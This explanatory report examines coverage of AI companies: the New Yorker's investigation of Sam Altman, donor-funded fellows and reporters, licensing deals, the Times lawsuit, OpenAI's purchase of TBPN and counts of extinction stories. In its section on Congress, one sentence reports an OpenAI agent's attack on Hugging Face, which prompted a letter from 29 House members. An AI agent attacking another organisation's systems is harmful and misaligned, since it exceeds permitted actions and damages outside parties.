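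Farrow spent many hours on the phone with Altman towards the end of the reporting, and left some things out when Altman persuaded him that they would be sensational even if they were true. A fair reporter should do this, but readers cannot judge what he left out. The article kept at least one trivial story. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a table tennis champion and then turning out to be one of the worst players in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke.

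Many sources were anonymous, and NonZero Newsletter described "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity. Farrow said people were very wary of being quoted at first and became more open over the 18 months. By the end, Sue Yoon, a former director, said under her own name that Altman could believe his own shifting sales pitches to the point of "fecklessness".

Farrow judged Altman less harshly than much of the coverage did. He told Remnick that he did not think of Altman as a villain and that Altman often believed what he was saying at the time. The Italian news site Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026) said the investigation described "un bugiardo cronico", a chronic liar. Some of the reporters' sources had used even harsher words, but Il Post left out the reporters' doubts about what the pattern meant.

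### Sources who run rival companies

Amodei now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, and Sutskever has his own AI company. Musk owns xAI and was about to face OpenAI in court. All three stood to gain if investors, customers or officials lost confidence in Altman just before OpenAI's share sale. Anthropic also had a recent grievance. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government stopped using its products. Marantz said Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position while privately negotiating for the same contract.

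Sutskever and Amodei wrote the documents while they worked at OpenAI, before either had a competing company to promote, so commercial rivalry cannot explain what they wrote, though it could explain why somebody let reporters see it years later. Office politics could also have influenced what they wrote. Farrow described a meeting at which Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of plotting against him. Altman named another executive as his source. When that executive came in and denied it, Altman denied having said so, according to someone who was there. The story makes Altman look dishonest, but it also suggests that he and Amodei were in conflict well before Amodei had a competing company.

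Farrow and Marantz dealt with the problem mainly by investigating the rivals too. Government officials, investors and competitors called Farrow nearly a dozen times to pass on sexual allegations about Altman. He spent months investigating them and found no evidence for them. The reporters published this finding and said who was spreading the claims, including intermediaries of Musk, some of whom he was paying. Musk declined to be interviewed. Farrow thought the false claims had done harm by distracting people from the better-supported ones.

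Addressing the allegations was better than ignoring them, because many people in the industry were repeating them as fact. Readers also had more reason to trust the reporters on other points, since they had rejected damaging material that rivals were eager to supply. But an article about one man cannot show whether his competitors are more honest. One investor told Farrow that Altman might belong at the bottom of a list of people who should build AGI, below several other leaders in the field, and several people put Musk lower still, but nobody had spent 18 months investigating those other leaders as the reporters had investigated Altman.

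### Replies from OpenAI and Altman

On the day the New Yorker published its article, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware asking them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon cited the article's report that Musk had hired investigators to look into Altman's private life. He wrote that Musk had "reached new lows", in a passage reproduced by ArcaMax. The office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said it was reviewing the letter. OpenAI thus relied on the article as evidence against Musk while disputing parts of its reporting on OpenAI.

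Early on Friday 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. That afternoon Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped might dissuade the next attacker from doing the same. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quoted much of the post. Altman wrote that "an incendiary article" about him had appeared a few days before. Someone had told him that it made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI, and he had brushed this aside. Now he was "awake in the middle of the night and pissed" and thought he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives".

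Most of the post was less angry. Altman wrote that avoiding conflict had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI" and that he had handled the dispute with the old board badly, and he apologized to people he had hurt. He said he was proud of refusing to give Musk control of the company. He called fear of AI justified, argued that no small group should control the technology, and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". He did not address the reporters' findings individually. He later took back "incendiary" in a post on X, explaining that he had chosen the word badly on a difficult day.

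The evidence does not suggest that the article led to the attack. The man police arrested was carrying writings that opposed AI and warned of "our impending extinction", according to court documents described in TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend*. The writings suggest that he was motivated by fear of the technology, which Altman himself had been warning about since 2015, rather than by anger about what Altman told his board.

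Casey Newton made a similar point in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. He condemned the violence but argued that public dislike of AI "was not invented by journalists", because the companies' own leaders had spent a decade calling their products dangerous. He also thought Altman's praise of democracy sounded hollow when OpenAI kept fighting attempts to regulate it. Its latest effort was to back an Illinois bill that would protect developers that publish safety reports from liability for serious harm, unless they caused it recklessly or intentionally. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

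### Washington reads OpenAI's policy paper

OpenAI published a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), on the same day as the article. The paper offered what the company called "people-first policy ideas" for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. The ideas included a public wealth fund, a four-day week and higher taxes on capital gains to pay for a larger safety net.

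Nguyen asked people who work on AI policy what they thought of the paper. Several found it useful in itself but doubted OpenAI would lobby for it. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guessed its writers were sincere. He wondered whether they would end up like earlier employees who had believed in the company's values, felt let down and resigned. Calvin called OpenAI's dealings with government "abysmal" but had some hope that the writers would stay involved.

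Goldman (2026) collected similar reactions for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said that people had made most of the same proposals at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously, though she called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate.

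Most of those who connected the paper with the article were journalists. None of the people Goldman quoted mentioned The New Yorker, and their objections rested on things they already knew, such as the subpoena Calvin had received. The article probably confirmed a distrust that was already common among people who follow AI policy closely. It may have had more effect on people who had never dealt with OpenAI, but reporters generally do not ask them for reactions.

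Farrow suspected that OpenAI had timed the paper deliberately. The company knew from the fact-checkers that the article was nearly ready. But it had also planned grants and a workshop in Washington to accompany the paper, and planning those takes longer than a few days, so at most it chose the release date with the article in mind. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of Altman, also thought the paper was a distraction, but from OpenAI's finances (Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*). By June more than 400 people and groups had sent OpenAI responses, so the article had not stopped them from engaging with the company.

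On 2 June OpenAI published a more detailed plan for federal law. It proposed to write several state laws into a national one, including California's SB 53, whose supporters it had subpoenaed the year before. OpenAI had good reason to put forward a plan even without Farrow and Marantz's article, though this one looks like a concession to the critics in the article. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* pointed out that the White House had issued an executive order on AI the day before OpenAI published its plan, and that two members of the House were circulating a draft bill that week.

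### Congress, the states and Musk's trial

On 8 May James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about conflicts of interest, asking for a briefing and for OpenAI's policies on them. Five of the nine footnotes in his letter (House Oversight Committee, 2026) refer to a Wall Street Journal article of 16 April by Berber Jin and Kate Clark. They had reported that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company into which he had put $375 million of his own. The deal would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. The letter also cites Reuters and Forbes, but not The New Yorker.

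Four days later a group of Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look closely at OpenAI's planned share sale. They wrote that Altman had "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to WHK Radio's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Their concern was again the subject of the Journal's reporting. Farrow and Marantz may have contributed to the suspicion, since they had also reported claims that Altman concealed financial interests. But the Journal had described a particular deal and its price, and a committee can demand the records of a deal much more easily than it can investigate a man's character.

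Florida's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI on 9 April, three days after the article. Fabbro (2026) reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that the attorney general's stated reasons were harm to children, danger to Americans and a mass shooting at Florida State University. None of these reasons relates to Altman's honesty.

In August, 29 House members wrote to Altman about the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), contains 23 numbered questions, several about whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises. The members cited the companies' own disclosures and reporting by Politico, Axios and Reuters, but not The New Yorker, though they could easily have cited it on those questions.

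The article came up briefly in Musk's lawsuit. When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about the New Yorker article that "basically calls you dishonest", and OpenAI's lawyers objected. Molo had by then spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, and the judge told him to move on, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live account.

Molo had better evidence in the testimony of Sutskever, Mira Murati and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that Altman, asked whether he always told the truth, said there were surely times in his life when he had not. He also said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. His lawyers accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's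 day in court*. The jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late (Feedbagel's *Elon Musk's combative cross-examination undermines his court testimony*), so it did not have to decide whether Altman was honest.

The article's subject helps explain why officials made so little use of it. Farrow and Marantz described many small deceptions that mattered because of what Altman might one day control. Attorneys general could use existing laws to threaten Meta, but no agency is responsible for deciding whether the head of an AI company is honest enough for the job. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, covered possible fraud and national security risks, and ended with the question of whether any of the legal issues could change OpenAI's course.

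Farrow suggested remedies in his interview with The Verge, though he said he was not recommending particular policies. Governments could, he said, require safety tests before release, review foreign deals for AI infrastructure and make companies keep written records of internal investigations. The last of these follows most directly from his findings about WilmerHale. He also suggested protecting whistleblowers, and the whistleblower bill had been in the Senate for almost a year by then.

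## Who pays for AI journalism and AI policy advice

The people who pay reporters and policy advisers can have an interest in their work, just as Sam Altman's competitors had an interest in what The New Yorker published about him. In October 2023 Politico reported that a foundation worried about extinction risk was paying for AI specialists in Congress. Two years later OpenAI made a similar complaint about an NBC News reporter whose pay came from a charity that the same foundation supports. The funding was real in both cases, but critics had much less evidence that it changed anyone's work.

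### Paid fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized Politico's evidence that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from a job at OpenAI.

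Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows and their allies would focus Congress on long-term risk and divert it from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Many of Politico's sources also saw a conflict of interest in the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation was an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

These complaints partly conflict. People who worried about long-term risk tended to want licences for the most powerful models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have been among the first companies to need them. One reply is that licences would also keep out smaller competitors. In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three, an economist,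 thought the idea did not apply when training a model could cost a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps most competitors out.

The main defence of the fellowships was that Congress lacked people who understood AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows for one or two years, told the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow does. The Examiner's article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna also run. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of such fellows. Lazzaro called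 the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy had published the names of the 15 people in its first class of technology fellows.

In an article that Wei and colleagues cite, Politico reported the same year that Google and Microsoft were also funding congressional staff who worked on AI. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, the fellows might have made their senators more cautious about strict rules, the opposite of what the critics in Politico's reporting expected of people worried about extinction.

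It is hard to tell what any one fellow achieved. The fellow from OpenAI may have helped turn Blumenthal's attention to human extinction in mid-2023, but the extinction statement may have done so too. The Examiner pointed to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The fellow arrived before the bill, but that timing is no better evidence of influence than a news story appearing before a bill, and Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped.

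The fellowships continued after Politico's article. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, counts it as a success that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. To a critic, the same fact would mean that the foundation's influence outlasts its payments. The article had a clearer effect on the foundation than on Congress. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, wrote that critical coverage, especially Politico's, had bothered Open Philanthropy, which had recently hired experienced political communications staff and changed its name.

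### Industry lobbyists gain ground

In spring 2024 Politico reported that a loose rival campaign led by IBM and Meta was winning. It also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

Politico's best evidence came from members of the House. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had said the year before that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House's AI task force, had been talking to IBM and its allies for months. He said licences were the wrong approach and that more of his colleagues now doubted that advanced models were that dangerous.

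The article cannot have caused the change it described, because that change had already happened. It did not reverse the change either, which continued under President Trump. Lobbying is a plausible part of the explanation. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. But Lieu's question was reasonable, and he could have asked it without hearing from a lobbyist.

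By then critics of the industry were also blaming companies for the lack of a law, whereas Politico's sources had worried about a foundation. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complained that Schumer's nine AI forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process that industry dominated. Congress has still not created the licensing system that Blumenthal wanted, so if the fellows were steering it towards strict rules on long-term risk, they had little success.

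### Media capture

Wei and colleagues also asked their experts which channels AI companies were using to influence American policy. Media capture, in which an industry gains influence over news outlets and, through them, over policymakers, came up in seven of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting by the companies came up in 15, and the capture of academic research in ten. Interviewees who worried about the media mentioned articles that companies pay for, events companies host jointly with news outlets, and journalists who defer to executives or belong to the same social circles.

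Two interviewees added that news outlets can be "super anti-tech". The researchers listed only these two as current or former congressional staff, so the two probably knew better than the other interviewees what kind of coverage reaches a legislator's office.

The study records experts' beliefs and does not measure newspaper coverage. The researchers did not choose the interviewees at random, and they excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Journalists' financial ties to AI developers have multiplied since the interviews, and some of those ties would be expected to make coverage more hostile.

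### Licensing deals

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles to train models or answer users' questions. In a January blog post, OpenAI (2024) cited its partnerships with news organizations as evidence that it supports journalism. The Atlantic signed a licensing deal with OpenAI that year. Damon Beres, the magazine's senior editor for technology, called it "a devil's bargain", and the staff union said it was "deeply troubled by the opaque agreement", according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news business.

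A deal like this would probably make a publisher gentler towards its partner, especially when the contract is about to expire. Readers can't easily judge how strong the temptation is unless they know what the deal is worth and when it ends.

The Atlantic's conduct since then is mostly reassuring. A year after signing with OpenAI, it published an extract from *Empire of AI*, by Karen Hao, to whom OpenAI had refused interviews. Beres openly criticized the deal while overseeing the coverage it might have softened. At other publications, staff have become more suspicious of OpenAI since their employers signed. Nieman Lab tested ChatGPT and found that it sent users to broken links for at least ten publications with OpenAI deals. Business Insider's union told managers it was worried that OpenAI was "downplaying rather than elevating our works".

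The business side of a magazine may be more exposed than its reporters. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, defended the OpenAI deal in a video. He also hosts *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast from Atlantic Re:think whose web page is in the "sponsored" section of the magazine's site. In *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, Tani (2026) reported in October that the podcast had caused friction at the magazine. The "sponsored" label indicates that someone paid, but a listener may well hear the head of The Atlantic interviewing people about AI and assume that the podcast is the magazine's journalism.

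### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. The companies reply that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The other news plaintiffs include the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and the publisher Ziff Davis. In October 2026 they filed a brief asking the judge not to decide the case for the companies without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The judge had not ruled by early November.

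The Times can easily afford the case. It spent $3.8 million on generative AI litigation in the third quarter of 2026, about 3 per cent of its operating profit, according to *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026), a Japanese article on the company's results. It could gain far more, because the publishers want damages for each article. They are claiming for 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Even $100 a work would come to more than $1 billion.

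This gives the Times a reason to be harder on OpenAI and Microsoft than on their competitors. OpenAI accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday". On 30 October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that supported its side, including one from the US government. Rijo noticed that OpenAI's selection left out a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia thought that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

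The lawsuit has also made public messages in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive" (reported by Abu-Fadel, 2026, in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). Outsiders would probably never have seen that admission if publishers had only signed deals.

A possible conflict of interest is a reason to check a story, but it is not evidence of bias, even though coverage that fits the theory is easy to find. The Intercept, one of the plaintiffs, still listed water use among AI's harms after Hao had corrected her figure, but Democracy Now!, which PayAuthors does not list as a plaintiff, had raised the same concern. The Times's article on Adam Raine's suicide could also be suspected of bias, but readers could compare it with the family's lawsuit.

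### Grants and fellowships for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, trains early-career reporters and pays for them to work in established newsrooms. A fellow in 2024 could receive up to $50,000 for a nine-month placement. The programme grew from seven fellows that year to 16 in 2025, and its hosts have included Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian and The Verge. The center also makes smaller grants, including a round in June that offered $1,000 to $20,000 for a piece of original reporting (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*).

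Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, as a funder.

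These donors mostly fear advanced AI, so their money will probably produce more stories about its dangers and about how developers behave. This could happen without donors interfering in any article. If a foundation pays for ten more reporters to cover AI companies, those companies will get more coverage, whatever each reporter concludes. The June grants covered six areas, including the conduct of leading AI companies, AI in government and the military, and AI's effects on jobs. None of the six was specifically about AI's benefits, though the center also invited general explainers.

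OpenAI's complaint concerned NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025), which reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of it, and that they considered the subpoenas a form of intimidation. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. OpenAI pointed this out to NBC privately, and NBC added a disclosure to the article.

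OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start. But as Tani described it, the company objected to who had paid for the story, not its contents. The subpoenas existed, and Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported on some of them for The New Yorker. Cillian Crosson, who runs the Tarbell Center, said OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". He also said the center never directs what its fellows cover. People at three of the host companies told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows.

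Tani nevertheless thought editors should hesitate to take on reporters paid by an organization with a point of view on one of the world's biggest stories. His employer, Semafor, had a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement within weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Refusing is hard for editors because the help is free and newsrooms are short of money. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced large layoffs.

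Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a Tarbell project and one of the publications that have covered OpenAI most closely. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, reviewed both of the 2025 books on the company. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), funders do not choose or review its stories, and it discloses the relationship when it reports on them. Transformer also tells readers that it thinks AI could pose large risks to society. In line with that view, Hashim complained that Hao was too quick to dismiss catastrophe, but he also called her reporting exemplary.

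Disclosing donors can help a newsroom's own staff too. Jessica Huseman of Votebeat, a non-profit news site about elections, told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters who notice a strange article should be able to check the donor list to see whether somebody with an interest in the subject has just made a large donation.

### OpenAI's purchase of a talk show

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live technology talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former entrepreneurs, and their guests had included Mark Zuckerberg and Altman. The price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2026) quoted.

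OpenAI is unlikely to have bought TBPN for its advertising income. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that TBPN expected about $5 million from advertisements in 2025 and that OpenAI planned to wind the advertising down. Even a price of $100 million would have been 20 times that annual revenue. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (Simo, 2026), Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company needed a new way to communicate and that the show would help create space for "a real, constructive conversation" about AI.

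Simo promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement protected this. Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Coogan argued that they could say whatever they liked because the show is live and nobody has to approve it first.

Hosts can avoid a subject even on a live broadcast, where an owner would find it difficult to censor remarks in advance. TBPN also gave up advertising, its other source of income. Simo announced that the hosts would help OpenAI with marketing and communications, in a department under Chris Lehane, who is in charge of the company's dealings with governments. This second job makes it harder to persuade anyone that their coverage of OpenAI is independent.

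Ownership is the strongest of these ties and probably makes coverage friendlier to OpenAI. The Decoder called the deal "lobbying dressed up as journalism". It is less clear how much independence the show had to lose, since Altman had invested in Coogan's first company and the two had known each other for about 13 years. The purchase could also affect who appears on the show. Axios doubted that executives of competing companies would still want to be interviewed there. If they stayed away, viewers would hear less criticism of OpenAI even if the hosts kept asking the same questions.

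### Reporters' partners and investments

Some conflicts of interest come from the reporter's personal life rather than the employer. In his Platformer column on the attack on Altman's house, Casey Newton disclosed his engagement to an Anthropic employee. One would expect the relationship to make him kinder to Anthropic and harder on OpenAI. The column did criticize OpenAI, but it cited an Illinois bill that readers could look up.

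Transformer has a stricter rule that bars reporters from directly covering an AI company that employs their spouse, and requires them to disclose the relationship when writing about its competitors. Under this rule, Newton could have written the same column about Altman, with the same disclosure, but could not have reported on Anthropic. A large newspaper can follow such a rule by giving the story to someone else. This is much harder for a newsletter that people read for one writer's views, and Platformer's readers would lose Newton's coverage of one of the most important AI companies.

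Transformer also forbids its staff to own shares in companies they cover or in funds that specialize in AI, though freelancers only have to tell their editor about possible conflicts. It does not disclose friendships, which is understandable because nobody could list them all, but personal ties matter in AI reporting. Kelsey Piper's long membership of the effective altruism movement probably helped her get OpenAI's exit agreements, and no rule about spouses or shares would have covered that connection.

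### Testing whether money changes coverage

The Washington Examiner came closest to testing the effect of a grant. It reviewed the articles published by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found some positive stories, but safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. Its examples included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres. Reporters without grants also write about all of these. The newspaper did not compare the fellows with anyone else, so its review cannot show that they covered AI differently from their colleagues.

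Testing whether a deal with an AI company changes a newspaper's coverage requires comparing it with similar newspapers that have no deal, because coverage of AI changes for many reasons at once. Suppose a newspaper signs a deal with OpenAI, and over the next year the share of its OpenAI stories that are critical falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If the share fell from 50 to 42 per cent at the comparison newspapers, the deal can explain a drop of only about two points, which could easily be chance.

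Fellowships need a different comparison, because editors who already wanted tougher coverage of AI may be the ones who ask for a fellow. A researcher could compare reporters who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and count what each group published over the following year. For lawsuits, a researcher could compare how harshly the Times covers similar incidents at OpenAI and at a developer it is not suing.

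A disinterested judge may be hard to find. When Tani asked a leading specialist in the ethics of non-profit media about the Tarbell fellowships, the specialist declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

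## What the coverage says and whom it quotes

Critics of AI journalism disagree about what is wrong with it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied coverage of technology for two decades, thinks reporters spread panic about human extinction. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a former director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thinks reporters too often repeat what companies tell them. Both complaints can apply to an article that repeats a chief executive's warning of extinction, but they cannot both be true of the typical article.

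Researchers have counted tens of thousands of articles about AI. Extinction was a small part of the coverage, at least until late 2024. People from the industry were often the largest group of sources, though it is less clear that reporters believed them.

### Panic and hype

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argues that coverage such as TIME's June 2023 cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", spreads because fear attracts readers. Steve Rose of The Guardian reported in 2023 that "worst case scenarios" for AI had drawn five times as many readers as "best case scenarios". Microsoft's chief technology officer said that Kevin Roose's account of a disturbing conversation with the company's Bing chatbot was among the most-read stories in the history of The New York Times.

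Her more serious complaint is that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without explaining that many come from two overlapping movements, the rationalists and the effective altruists, or that a few very rich donors pay for much of the work. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds it. These are equally good questions to ask about a company's promises. Politico did ask them in 2023 about the AI fellows in Congress. But nobody seems to have counted how many extinction stories mention the funders, so this part of her complaint is untested.

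Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (republished by Nieman Lab in May 2024), accepted that some outlets are obsessed with killer robots but argued that most of the research points the other way. A Canadian team had found that the press treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues had reviewed 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. Reporters who accept claims about what AI can do, or soon will, help inflate expectations. *AI Hype in Journalism*, which introduces a special issue on the subject, blames both journalism's own norms and the industry's rhetoric.

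Weiss-Blatt and Nielsen both cite what appears to be the same study of British headlines from early 2023. Weiss-Blatt took from it that only 13 per cent of the headlines were about positive uses of AI, while Nielsen took from it that the headlines alternated between promise and danger. Both readings are possible, because a headline that isn't positive could be about students who cheat, or explain what a chatbot is, rather than warn of extinction.

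### How often stories mention extinction

The largest count comes from the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues. They searched for English-language news articles about AI published online between January 2022 and October 2024, and obtained the full text of 42,853. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to list the negative effects each article described, and it found at least one in 16,312 articles. About half of those (50.6 per cent) covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal risks and rights. Only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks, a category that included loss of control and AI-driven nuclear war as well as extinction. That is roughly 1,180 articles, or less than 3 per cent of the full sample.

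Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the effects by hand and agreed almost completely. GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of these in a plainly wrong category, but the researchers reported only the categories in which it had found at least 70 per cent of the examples. Even if it missed three in every ten existential risks and produced no false positives, the true share of risk articles would be only about 10 per cent.

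The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers could not get the text of nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was behind the Financial Times's paywall, so they probably missed it. They also gave a front page the same weight as a short item that hardly anyone read. If every extinction story did attract five times as many readers as any other AI story, extinction would account for about 12 per cent of the reading instead of 3. This is a generous assumption, since Rose was comparing worst cases with best cases at one newspaper.

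Smaller studies of American newspapers had similar findings. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), analysed 300 randomly chosen articles from the same three newspapers and identified eight main frames, which included misuse, work and the environment but not extinction. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the Times and the Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

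Worry about losing control of AI predates 2023. Fast and Horvitz had already found it growing in a survey of 30 years of New York Times coverage, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched the Nexis news database for articles on AI and existential risk and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The number began to climb around 2017. Nobody read the results one by one, and they are few compared with the total coverage of AI. The European Commission's research service, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI alone between January 2022 and July 2025.

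No one seems to have published a year-by-year count of extinction stories since 2023. Weiss-Blatt herself thought the mood had moved from threat towards opportunity by the time she wrote. The 27-country sample ends well before Senator Sanders put warnings of extinction into a bill on data centres, so it cannot show whether extinction has since become a more common subject. "Panic" describes the average AI story in that sample poorly, but it fits TIME's cover and the British front pages of 2023 much better, and more people probably noticed those.

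Fear of catastrophe can also appear in articles on other subjects. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, de Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Magalhães and Smit call the coverage a "technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over a technology that is certain to arrive but has uncertain results. They reject the idea that journalists have systematically hyped AI. But Magalhães thinks that by treating AI as inevitable, journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech", and that they should have given more space to people who wanted to resist AI.

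### Who gets quoted

The claim that industry leads the coverage owes much to *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, and 33 per cent of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, so its figures are dated.

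More recent counts vary by country. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked at The New York Times from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people it quoted worked for technology companies. Only 3.5 per cent of the people it mentioned came from civil society. She also noticed that the newspaper tended to treat people inside the industry as experts and people outside it as sceptics. (Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm concerned with the politics of technology, which wants a wider range of sources.)

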